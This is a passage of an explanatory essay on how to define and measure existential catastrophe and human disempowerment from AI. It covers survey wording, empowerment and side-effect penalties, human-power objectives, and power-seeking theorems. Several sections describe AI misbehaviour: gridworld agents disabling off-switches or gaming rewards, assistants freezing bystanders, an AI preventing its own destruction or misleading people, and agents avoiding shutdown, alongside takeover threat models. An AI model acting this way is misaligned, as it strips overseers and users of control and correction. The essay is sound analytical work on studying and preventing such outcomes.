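Cotton-Barratt and Ord raise a different problem, which is that potential can be partly lost. Suppose the totalitarian regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If we call the takeover an existential catastrophe and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent after all. If we refuse to call it one, we exclude exactly the kind of event we want to prevent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the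 average value, v, of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, p:

E = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

For example, suppose E is 80 before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and humanity has a 5% chance of escaping and returning to its earlier position. The takeover reduces E to 4, a loss of 95%. If the chance of escape later disappears, E falls to 0, which is a second catastrophe. If humanity escapes, E rises back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

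"Value" in this definition means whatever we care about and want, so the definition mentions no particular harm, species or machine. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that the definition in terms of potential is equivalent if we interpret "potential" in the best way. But the sum requires a value and a probability for every possible future, and nobody can supply them for the column that Steele and Stefánsson's tenant labels "???". Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, which don't depend on what anyone knows. A claim that E has fallen could then be true even if nobody could list the futures or calculate how far it had fallen. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, the ones a person's evidence supports. If we use those, the limits of our awareness affect both whether something counts as a catastrophe and how large we estimate it to be.

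Someone who distrusts the word "value" could turn to physics and describe the catastrophe as a collapse in the share of reachable matter and energy under human control. This description is less neutral than it sounds. The forecaster of 1700 could not have written it, because physicists worked out the modern concept of energy only in the nineteenth century, and it still uses the words "human" and "control". The share also doesn't determine whether an outcome is bad. Less than a billionth of the sun's light reaches the Earth, so humans already control almost none of the energy in the solar system, and nobody considers this a catastrophe. A high share can also be bad, since the totalitarian regime is human and might one day control all of that energy.

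### Restating a wording for a changed world

A writer can find out which categories a statement of risk depends on by describing a world in which one of its terms no longer clearly applies, then asking whether the catastrophe has happened there. If people who agree on all the facts about that world can't agree on the answer, the term they disagree about should be replaced or defined.

Three imagined worlds are useful for stating the risk with fewer assumptions. In the first, everyone has moved into software copies that remember their former lives and run their own affairs, and no living human bodies remain. In the second, each person has merged so closely with an AI system that nobody can say which of the two made a decision. In the third, AI systems take over work and government across two centuries, and the last human dies peacefully of old age. The AI systems carry on human languages,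 science and music.

| Wording | Uploaded minds | Merged humans and AIs | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Depends on whether a copy is human | No, if a merged person is still human | Yes, unless the AI systems count as human |
| Humans lose control to AI | No, if the copies are human | No verdict, because there are no longer two parties | Yes |
| Large loss of potential or expected value | Depends on the value of life as software | Depends on the value of a merged life | Depends on the value of the successors' future |
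| Humans lose their share of matter and energy | Depends on whether a copy is human | No verdict, because nobody can say who is in control | Yes |

The word "event" also fits the third world poorly. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Gradual replacement doesn't even need a trigger. We can avoid the problem by comparing two dates, for example how much influence humans have in 2030 and in 2230.

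The verdicts that remain open depend either on what is valuable or on who counts as human. The philosopher Sauchelli takes up the second question in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, and complains that writers on existential risk rarely specify what they mean by "humanity" or "us". Each of us is a human organism according to animalism, and a mind or self according to the psychological approach. An animalist can say that the patient on the ventilator still exists, but a supporter of the psychological approach would say she does not.

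Plain animalism is too narrow for many of these writers. Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, and Greaves would not be concerned merely because our successors had evolved into a different species. Sauchelli therefore considers widening animalism to cover any organism suitably related to *Homo sapiens*, for instance by ancestry and by the ability to appreciate our culture. The wider view includes our evolved descendants but excludes machines.

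But suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. The widened animalism implies that they have gone extinct, even if they later choose to return to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would reject this conclusion, and that the psychological approach would suit them better.

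The psychological approach also has surprising results. If our survival requires continuity of memory, an event that broke everyone's memories at once would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody's body died. And if functionalism is true, so that a mental state depends on what it does and not on what it is made of, some AI systems might count as some of us. A world in which only they remained might then not be a catastrophe, depending on how it came about, for example if they had tried and failed to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster. Sauchelli is not convinced that a machine can have the relevant kind of consciousness, and so doubts that present AI systems qualify.

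So a definition of "us" has to be wide enough to include our descendants and narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI. Someone who cares about value wherever it occurs doesn't need to define "us", but must then decide whether the lives of uploaded minds have value, and people will probably disagree about that for much the same reasons. A more modest solution is to state which beings the claim covers. "No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains" is true of the first and third worlds, and false of the second if merging leaves the human body alive. This wording is clear, but if everyone had happily moved into software, we might not care whether it was true.

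### What wording does to the numbers

Researchers have tested whether such distinctions affect estimates by trying several wordings on large numbers of people. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2023 survey, which gave random groups different versions of one question. The general version asked how likely AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second asked about the same outcome as a result of human inability to control advanced AI. A third, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, set a limit of 100 years.

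In another question, participants assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Wording in the 2023 survey | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 47% |
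| The same, through inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Overall effect "extremely bad" | 5% | 38% |

Answers to the second version should not be higher than answers to the first, because any case in which uncontrollable AI causes extinction is also a case in which AI advances cause it. Yet the median was 10% for the second version and 5% for the first. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, but the difference could also be chance. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of a group answers 10% or more. Of the 661 people who saw the second version, 51% did so, compared with 47% of the 1,321 who saw the first.

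The "extremely bad" wording matters more for outcomes beyond our concepts because it covers extinction and anything else equally terrible, including whatever nobody has thought of. Yet it received the fewest answers of 10% or more. One possible reason is that participants had to divide a fixed total among five answers. Another, raised in a comment under *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, is that some people may think severe disempowerment would be good. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes participants imagined were extinction or disempowerment. The survey also asked 1,345 participants to rate their concern about eleven named scenarios, and only 115 added one under "other", so wording that leaves room for unnamed outcomes apparently does not get people to think about them.

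Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when machines will surpass humans. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this 69-year gap as a framing effect. Grace and colleagues are less sure, because only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

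AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The underlying change again looks smaller than a doubling, because across the three versions together, 51% of participants answered at least 10%, compared with roughly 47% in 2023.

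Comparisons between different surveys are harder to interpret. In a 2022 study that asked only about extinction by 2100, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Leaving out disempowerment may have lowered these figures, but the participants and the time limit were different too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard, who were asked the general question with the word "unimpeded" added. The added word may explain part of the difference, but so may the audience's choice to attend an event about AI risk.

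Language models' answers to the general question vary far less than researchers' answers do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo human writing, including published surveys. Their narrower range doesn't mean that they rest on a clearer definition of disempowerment. The prompt also asked each model to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, with no option for "something else".

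### Can a description do without any ontology?

Every wording so far relies on some terms we must already understand. Someone could try to remove all of them and describe only an outcome's structure, meaning the pattern of relations among things, without specifying the things or the relations. Critch comes close to this in an interview that *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes. He compares humanity to a car that has to stay on the road, and describes existential safety as staying within one region of a space of possible states. This description mentions no particular harm, but someone still has to label the region "humans exist".

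Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that if we know only structure, with every label removed, we know almost nothing about that world except how many things it contains.

If we remove the labels from the claim that an AI system controls a company and the company controls an army, we get "There are three things and a relation R such that the first has R to the second, the second has R to the third, and R holds for no other pair." This is true of a kitchen that contains only a spoon, a teapot and a cat. In mathematics, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so R can be the set {(spoon, teapot), (teapot, cat)}. The claim is true of any three or more objects, because we can choose three and leave the rest out of R.

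Newman was writing about physics, and applying his objection to AI risk is an inference, though it seems a natural one. Suppose someone warns that "some quantity that is now large will fall to zero and never recover". The warning names nothing from our present ontology, but it will come true in the best possible future as well as the worst, since the number of living people born before 2020 is one such quantity. Such warnings deserve to be called unfalsifiable.

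One reply to Newman is that not every set of pairs is a genuine relation. The spoon isn't connected to the teapot in the same way that the teapot is connected to the cat, whereas control is a real causal connection. If R has to be genuine, the kitchen no longer fits the description. But we would normally use our own categories to decide which relations are genuine, so the description seems to depend on them again. A defender can answer that whether a relation is genuine is a fact about the world, whatever anybody thinks. The description could then stay true or false however our concepts change, but we might have no way to check it.

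The other reply is to keep a few familiar words and use "something" in place of the ones we lack, a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey developed for scientific theories. The forecaster of 1700 had no concept of ozone, but she could have written, "There is something in the upper air that shields our skin from the sun, and human industry will thin it." This would have been informative and true. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman pointed out in 1985 that if we keep only a theory's words for what people can observe, its claims about everything else again amount to little more than a count of objects. The forecaster's sentence avoids this because she also keeps "shields" and "thin", which connect the unknown thing to her skin and to industry.

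Her sentence still assumes an ontology, since it would lose its point if skin, sun or industry no longer existed or we no longer used those concepts. Uploaded minds, for example, would have no skin to protect. If she wrote "whatever keeps us alive" instead of "our skin", the warning would apply to more worlds, but her neighbours would have less idea what to protect.

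## Measuring loss of control without naming the outcome

A driver whose steering fails knows she has lost control before she knows where the car will end up, because the car goes the same way whether she turns the wheel left or right. Researchers have used a similar idea to build measures that track what someone can still bring about, regardless of what actually happens. In principle, these measures could detect humanity's disempowerment even if nobody had words for the world that followed.

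### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. To explain the motivation, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open, and would rather be free than imprisoned, whatever their plans are. Empowerment is meant to quantify this kind of preparedness without specifying what the agent is preparing for.

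The measure treats the world as a communication channel. A telephone line carries information from a speaker to a listener, and the world carries information from an agent's actions to her later observations. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information it could carry. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the version for a single action, which in slightly different notation is:

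Emp(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O | s)

Here s is the agent's present situation, A is her action, O is what she observes afterwards, and p(a) is the probability with which she chooses each action a. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that somebody who sees only O learns about A:

I(A; O | s) = Σ p(a) · p(o | a, s) · log₂ [p(o | a, s) / p(o | s)]

The sum runs over every pair of an action a and an observation o. The fraction compares the chance of observing o after action a with the overall chance of observing o. If the agent's action makes no difference to what she observes, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information I are both 0. The "max" picks the way of choosing actions that makes I largest, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what she usually does.

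A person who can reliably produce any of N outcomes and tell them apart has log₂ N bits of empowerment. Counting the possible outcomes would not work, because a person waiting for a coin to land faces two outcomes but controls neither, so her empowerment is zero.

### A hut with four buttons

Suppose a woman lives in a mountain hut with a stove and a radio transmitter. One of her four buttons turns on both devices, one turns on only the stove, one turns on only the transmitter, and one turns both off. The buttons lead to four distinct states, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An AI system then takes over the transmitter and keeps it switched off. Her four buttons now lead to only two states, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit. We can measure this loss without saying why the AI took over the transmitter or whether that was bad.

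But suppose the person measuring has only a thermometer. It groups the four states into two pairs, warm and cold, so the measurement is 1 bit before the AI intervenes. It is also 1 bit afterwards, because the stove still works. Someone with only a radio receiver would get a different result again.

| What the observer can detect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stove and transmitter | 2 bits | 1 bit |
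| Stove only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Transmitter only | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The forecaster of 1700 would be in the same position as the person with the thermometer. She would understand the stove, but she would have no concept of radio and no way to detect it. She could apply the formula correctly and conclude that the woman had lost nothing. Measuring empowerment therefore doesn't require a name for the outcome, but it still depends on how somebody tells states apart, which is part of an ontology.

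Some versions of the measure make the choice explicit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" in the formula, which selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. A researcher can also set the sensor to include the full state, but this covers only what is in her model, which can't include anything she has no concept of. Continuous quantities raise another difficulty. If the stove had a dial instead of a switch, it would in theory have infinitely many settings. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that for such quantities the result can depend on the resolution of the measurement, and may be infinite if there is no noise.

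A defender of empowerment can reply that important losses tend to affect other things over time. If the woman uses her transmitter to order firewood, the hut will be cold in a month whichever button she presses, and the thermometer will show it. A long enough time horizon can make up for a crude sensor. But the warning comes a month late, and there is none unless the loss affects something the observer can measure.

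### Penalising an AI for closing off options

AI safety researchers first tried measures of this kind on the smaller problem of unintended side effects. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way because nobody told it to avoid the vase. Its designers can't list everything it should leave alone, but they can penalise it for making things impossible that were possible before.

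Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, began with the simplest penalty, which depends on how hard it is to get back to an earlier state. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, takes an average over all states:

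d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state and s′ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every x in S. R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can reach x from s. It is 1 if the robot is already in x, and lower the longer x takes to reach. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

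Averaging over states makes the penalty depend on how the designer divides them up. Suppose a world contains only a vase, and distance doesn't matter. If the designer distinguishes 99 places where the intact vase could stand, plus one state in which it is broken, breaking it puts 99 of the 100 states out of reach, and the penalty is 0.99. If she distinguishes only "intact" and "broken", the penalty is 0.5.

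The baseline matters too, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry human. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the sushi away. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent rescues it, collects the reward and puts it back on the belt to break. Relative reachability avoided both problems when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

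Attainable utility preservation (AUP) generalises the approach from states to goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but must remain about equally able to pursue:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises its reward R for the main task minus a share of the penalty:

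R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the result does not depend on the units of reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. The penalty uses absolute values, so gains in ability count as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any goal better than it could if switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch.

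Turner and colleagues compared agents in five gridworlds:

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a pacing human | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
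| Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The results don't clearly favor measures based on goals over measures based on states. The relative reachability agent ignored gains and used the older baseline, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their choices for both. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model for looking ahead, failed the off-switch test.

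The use of random auxiliary goals is more relevant to unnamed outcomes. The researchers normally used thirty, but five were enough, even though none had anything to do with crates or humans. They argue that abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. For example, breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified but didn't. If this holds generally, we could protect options that matter to us without knowing which ones they are.

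However, the random goals assigned rewards to the states of a tiny world, and the harms they prevented were differences between those same states. A thousand random goals defined over thermometer readings could protect the transmitter only through its effect on the firewood, because none of them could distinguish a hut where the transmitter works from one where it doesn't.

Later work has made AUP easier to tune but has not removed this limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives statistical guarantees about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Someone presumably still has to recognise those outcomes when they occur.

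### Human power as an objective for AI

AUP and relative reachability measure what the AI can still do, which is at best an indirect guide to what people can do. If a chauffeur decides on every route, the car can still reach every street in the city, but the passenger no longer chooses among them.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure people's abilities directly, and propose that an AI should try to increase them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, cautiously suggested that this might be safer than giving an AI an ordinary utility function to maximise. They developed the idea further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their complaint about empowerment is that it has no clear connection to people's ability to attain goals. They therefore start from a set of goals that a person might have,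 and estimate the probability q that she would attain each one if she tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate takes into account that she makes mistakes. In simplified notation, her power in bits is:

Power = log₂ (q₁^ζ + q₂^ζ + … + qₙ^ζ)

The exponent ζ gives more weight to goals a person can attain reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. A person who can attain either of two goals with certainty then has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, while a person with a 50% chance at each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

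An AI that maximised this kind of power would differ from one that maximised empowerment. It would stop adding options to a menu once people became likely to choose one by mistake. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. In one toy model, where people err 10% of the time, it asks once. It would usually let people pause it, unless they depended on it too much.

The system would also probably stop people from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently, and it might give them false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as measured. But a high score would do little to reassure someone worried about losing control to an AI if she couldn't destroy it. One remedy Heitzig and Potham propose is to make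 the system assume that it may break down or turn against people, so that it treats people's dependence on it as a risk.

### Choosing the horizon, the people and the goals

Anyone who uses these measures has to decide how far ahead to look. A woman who signs away her pension at thirty may lose nothing that a ten-year measurement would detect. Frequent measurements can also hide slow losses. Suppose people lose 1% of their remaining control each year. An alarm that compares each year with the one before and goes off at a 5% loss will never sound, even though people will have lost half their control after 69 years. Comparing each year with a fixed starting year avoids this problem.

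The user must also decide whose actions count, and what counts as an action. In the imagined world of merged humans and AIs, there is no separate human action to put into the formula. The definition of an action matters even for one ordinary person. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how actions are encoded. For example, the places a person can reach in three actions depend on whether "walk to the station" is one action or a thousand.

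Some researchers leave out the "max" and calculate the information from people's actual behaviour, which is easier. A commuter who takes the same train every morning then seems to have no control over where she goes, even if she could take any other train. The result also depends on whether the calculation uses the real effects of her actions or the effects she expects. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the first objective empowerment and the second subjective empowerment. An AI that stopped carrying out people's instructions while telling them that all was well would reduce only their objective empowerment, so a survey that asked them how much control they had would find no change.

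Choosing the goals is just as difficult. Heitzig and Potham warn that a list of goals can distort the result if some goals are much broader than others or have many more variations. If a list has fifty entries for ice cream flavours and one for "hold an election", abolishing elections will look like a minor loss. They consider making every state of the world a goal, which avoids the need to choose a list but makes the result depend again on how the modeller divides the world into states.

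### Control over the wrong things

A person can have high empowerment by controlling things that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three turns in which to act. One robot blocks all four goals but gives her a board with seven switches. She can flip one switch or none in each turn, which makes eight options, so over three turns she has 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the board and lets her attain any one of the goals. She can attain one of four goals in one of three turns, or none, which makes 13 options and log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, so an AI that maximised her empowerment would block her goals and give her the switches.

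Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider a rewired interface. In a lift with swapped buttons, for example, each button reliably takes passengers to a floor they didn't ask for. Until they learn the new wiring, they never reach the floor they want, but their empowerment is unchanged because different buttons still lead to different floors.

One reply is to measure goal attainment instead, as Heitzig and Potham do. This gives the right answer in both examples, provided the list of goals includes the ones people actually have. Another reply is that empowerment is still useful as an upper limit on how many goals a person can be sure of attaining. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove, for a simple model with one person and mutually exclusive goals, that someone who can attain any of N goals with certainty must have at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. Below that level, she can't be sure of attaining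 whichever of the N goals she chooses. But high empowerment doesn't show that she can attain any of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they study would be a safe objective on its own.

People can also have a lot of control in a terrible world. In a famine, someone who can walk to any of a thousand empty shops has about 10 bits of empowerment but no food. Defenders can answer that empowerment isn't meant to measure how good the world is. Turner and colleagues, for instance, want to preserve the ability to correct a mistake, whatever it turns out to be. This is a reasonable aim for outcomes we can't yet describe, since people who keep enough control can respond once they understand what has happened. But keeping control doesn't help if the outcome kills them first, or if they control everything except what needs correcting.

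### When people's control conflicts

Giving one person more control can take it away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user in a gridworld that also contained a bystander. They generated 400 five-by-five layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Depending on their abilities, assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96% of layouts, and those that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27% to 56%.

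Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and could also freeze the bystander for three turns. The goal-inferring kind learned to freeze the bystander whenever the user was nearby, possibly because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box that blocked the way. These worlds are very small, and the calculation looked only three steps ahead, but they show that an AI can disempower someone without having any goal that concerns them.

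As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

Adding up two people's empowerment gives them equal weight, but it also lets a large gain for one outweigh the other's loss. Heitzig and Potham instead combine individual power in a way that protects those who have least:

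Total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · Power)

The sum runs over all the people concerned, and ξ sets how much protection the weakest get. Suppose five people have 1 bit each and an AI's action would reduce one of them to 0. If ξ is 2, no gain for just three of the others can compensate, however large, but a gain for all four can if each ends up with more than 2 bits. If ξ is 3, no gain for all four is large enough. Someone has to choose ξ and decide who is included in the sum. Heitzig and Potham expect the question of who counts as human to arise here, as it does for verbal definitions of extinction and disempowerment.

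## Predicting the result without the steps

A measure of control can show that people are losing influence only after the loss has begun. Foreseeing the loss requires predicting the behaviour of an AI system that may use methods nobody has thought of. Chess players face a mild version of this problem when they play a strong computer, because they can predict that it will win but not which move it will make next.

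### Deep Blue and a random player

Vinge's principle is that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the more certain they could be that it would win and the less certain of its next move. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of doubt about a more capable agent's actions and confidence about the result.

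A comment under the entry objects that a person could predict every move by working through the program on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculation. She would also be finding the move by running Deep Blue by hand rather than by understanding chess.

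Suppose a club player is about to face Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. She has no idea which it will choose, so she gives each a 5% probability. These probabilities are well calibrated, because Deep Blue will play exactly one of the 20 moves, so a move she rates at 5% is played 5% of the time on average. Now suppose she faces a different machine, which chooses every move at random according to her probabilities.

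| Her beliefs | Deep Blue | Random player |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each legal move | 5% | 5% |
| Likely meaning of an odd move | She has overlooked something | The machine has blundered |
| Chance that the machine wins | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

It seems as if the first row should settle the last one, since the moves of a chess game determine who wins. The rule that connects them is:

P(win) = Σ P(m) · P(win | m)

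The sum runs over the 20 legal moves. P(m) is the chance of move m, and P(win | m) is the chance that the machine wins after playing it. P(m) is 0.05 for both machines, so the difference must come from P(win | m). If Deep Blue plays m, it has probably found that m is better than the alternatives, and it will choose its later moves in the same way. She might therefore put P(win | m) at 0.99 for every m, which gives 20 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.99. She learns nothing about whether m is good from the random player's choice of it, and that player's later moves will also be random. If she puts P(win | m) at 0.01 for this machine, the total is 0.01.

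A player with unlimited time could follow every possible game to its end. She could not give every move a 5% probability on every turn and still believe that Deep Blue was better than the random player. More likely, she would see which moves were bad and stop giving them 5%. A player with limited time gives the moves equal probabilities because of what she doesn't know about chess, and Deep Blue can evaluate moves better than she can.

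### What the inference depends on

The club player can predict that she will lose because Deep Blue is much better at chess than she is. Against an equal, she would be unsure of the result as well as the moves. She also has to know Deep Blue's goal. If its programmers had secretly set it to lose, its moves would be just as hard to predict, but she would win. The outcome also has to depend on skill, since Deep Blue would have no advantage over her at roulette.

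The goal matters most when the outcome is beyond our concepts. She can predict checkmate in her own terms because she knew the word before she met the machine. If an AI had a goal that no human could describe, she could conclude only that the AI would probably achieve it, and she would not know what to prepare for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the inference to superintelligence in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use Stockfish 17, a much stronger modern program, instead of Deep Blue as their example, and expect the same pattern outside chess. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve whatever it is aiming for.

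Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what a mature AI would want, however. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage from their book that calls such an AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict". Yet the book's title predicts that everyone will die. To predict that without knowing the AI's goal, they need a claim about what a superintelligence would do whatever its goal was.

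### When nobody knows the goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most final goals favour the same few means. If it is true, we might predict some of what an AI would seek without knowing its final goal, much as someone who found an abandoned alien machine might recognise cables that carried electricity without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the means that Bostrom identified: self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI that proves theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. An AI that makes paperclips could use money too, and switching off either AI would stop it from pursuing its goal.

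If the thesis is true, we can predict some of a superintelligence's behavior without sharing its concepts. For example, we could expect it to gather energy and resist shutdown, even if nobody could say why. Bostrom concludes that it could have reasons to remove people, because they use the same resources and might try to switch it off.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved mathematical results about part of this thesis. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which state it is in, and each state carries a reward. The agent behaves optimally, so it gets the highest total reward available. They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

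POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

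For example, suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After a permanent shutdown the agent has only one state left, so its power is the average of one such number, or 1/2. If it can instead stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, it can pick the better of the two. Its power is then the average of the higher of two such numbers, or 2/3.

The result doesn't depend on this choice of random numbers. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and shuffle them among the states in every possible way. If the agent's options in one state include a copy of its options in another, the first state gives it more power than the second in at least as many shuffles as the reverse. They also prove, under further conditions, that keeping more options open is optimal in at least as many shuffles as giving them up.

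Shutdown is a special case. Suppose an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the four rewards differ, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, proves for a toy world of this kind that avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least three-quarters of the shuffles. The share could be much higher in a world with more places to settle. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

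These proofs depend only on which states lead to which others, not on what the states contain, so they could help reason about outcomes that nobody can describe. They cover only optimal agents that can see everything in a finite world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide some information. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory from optimal to learned behaviour. A larger gap is that the 2019 results concern options and shutdown, not harm to people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others.

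### Counting goals and knowing them

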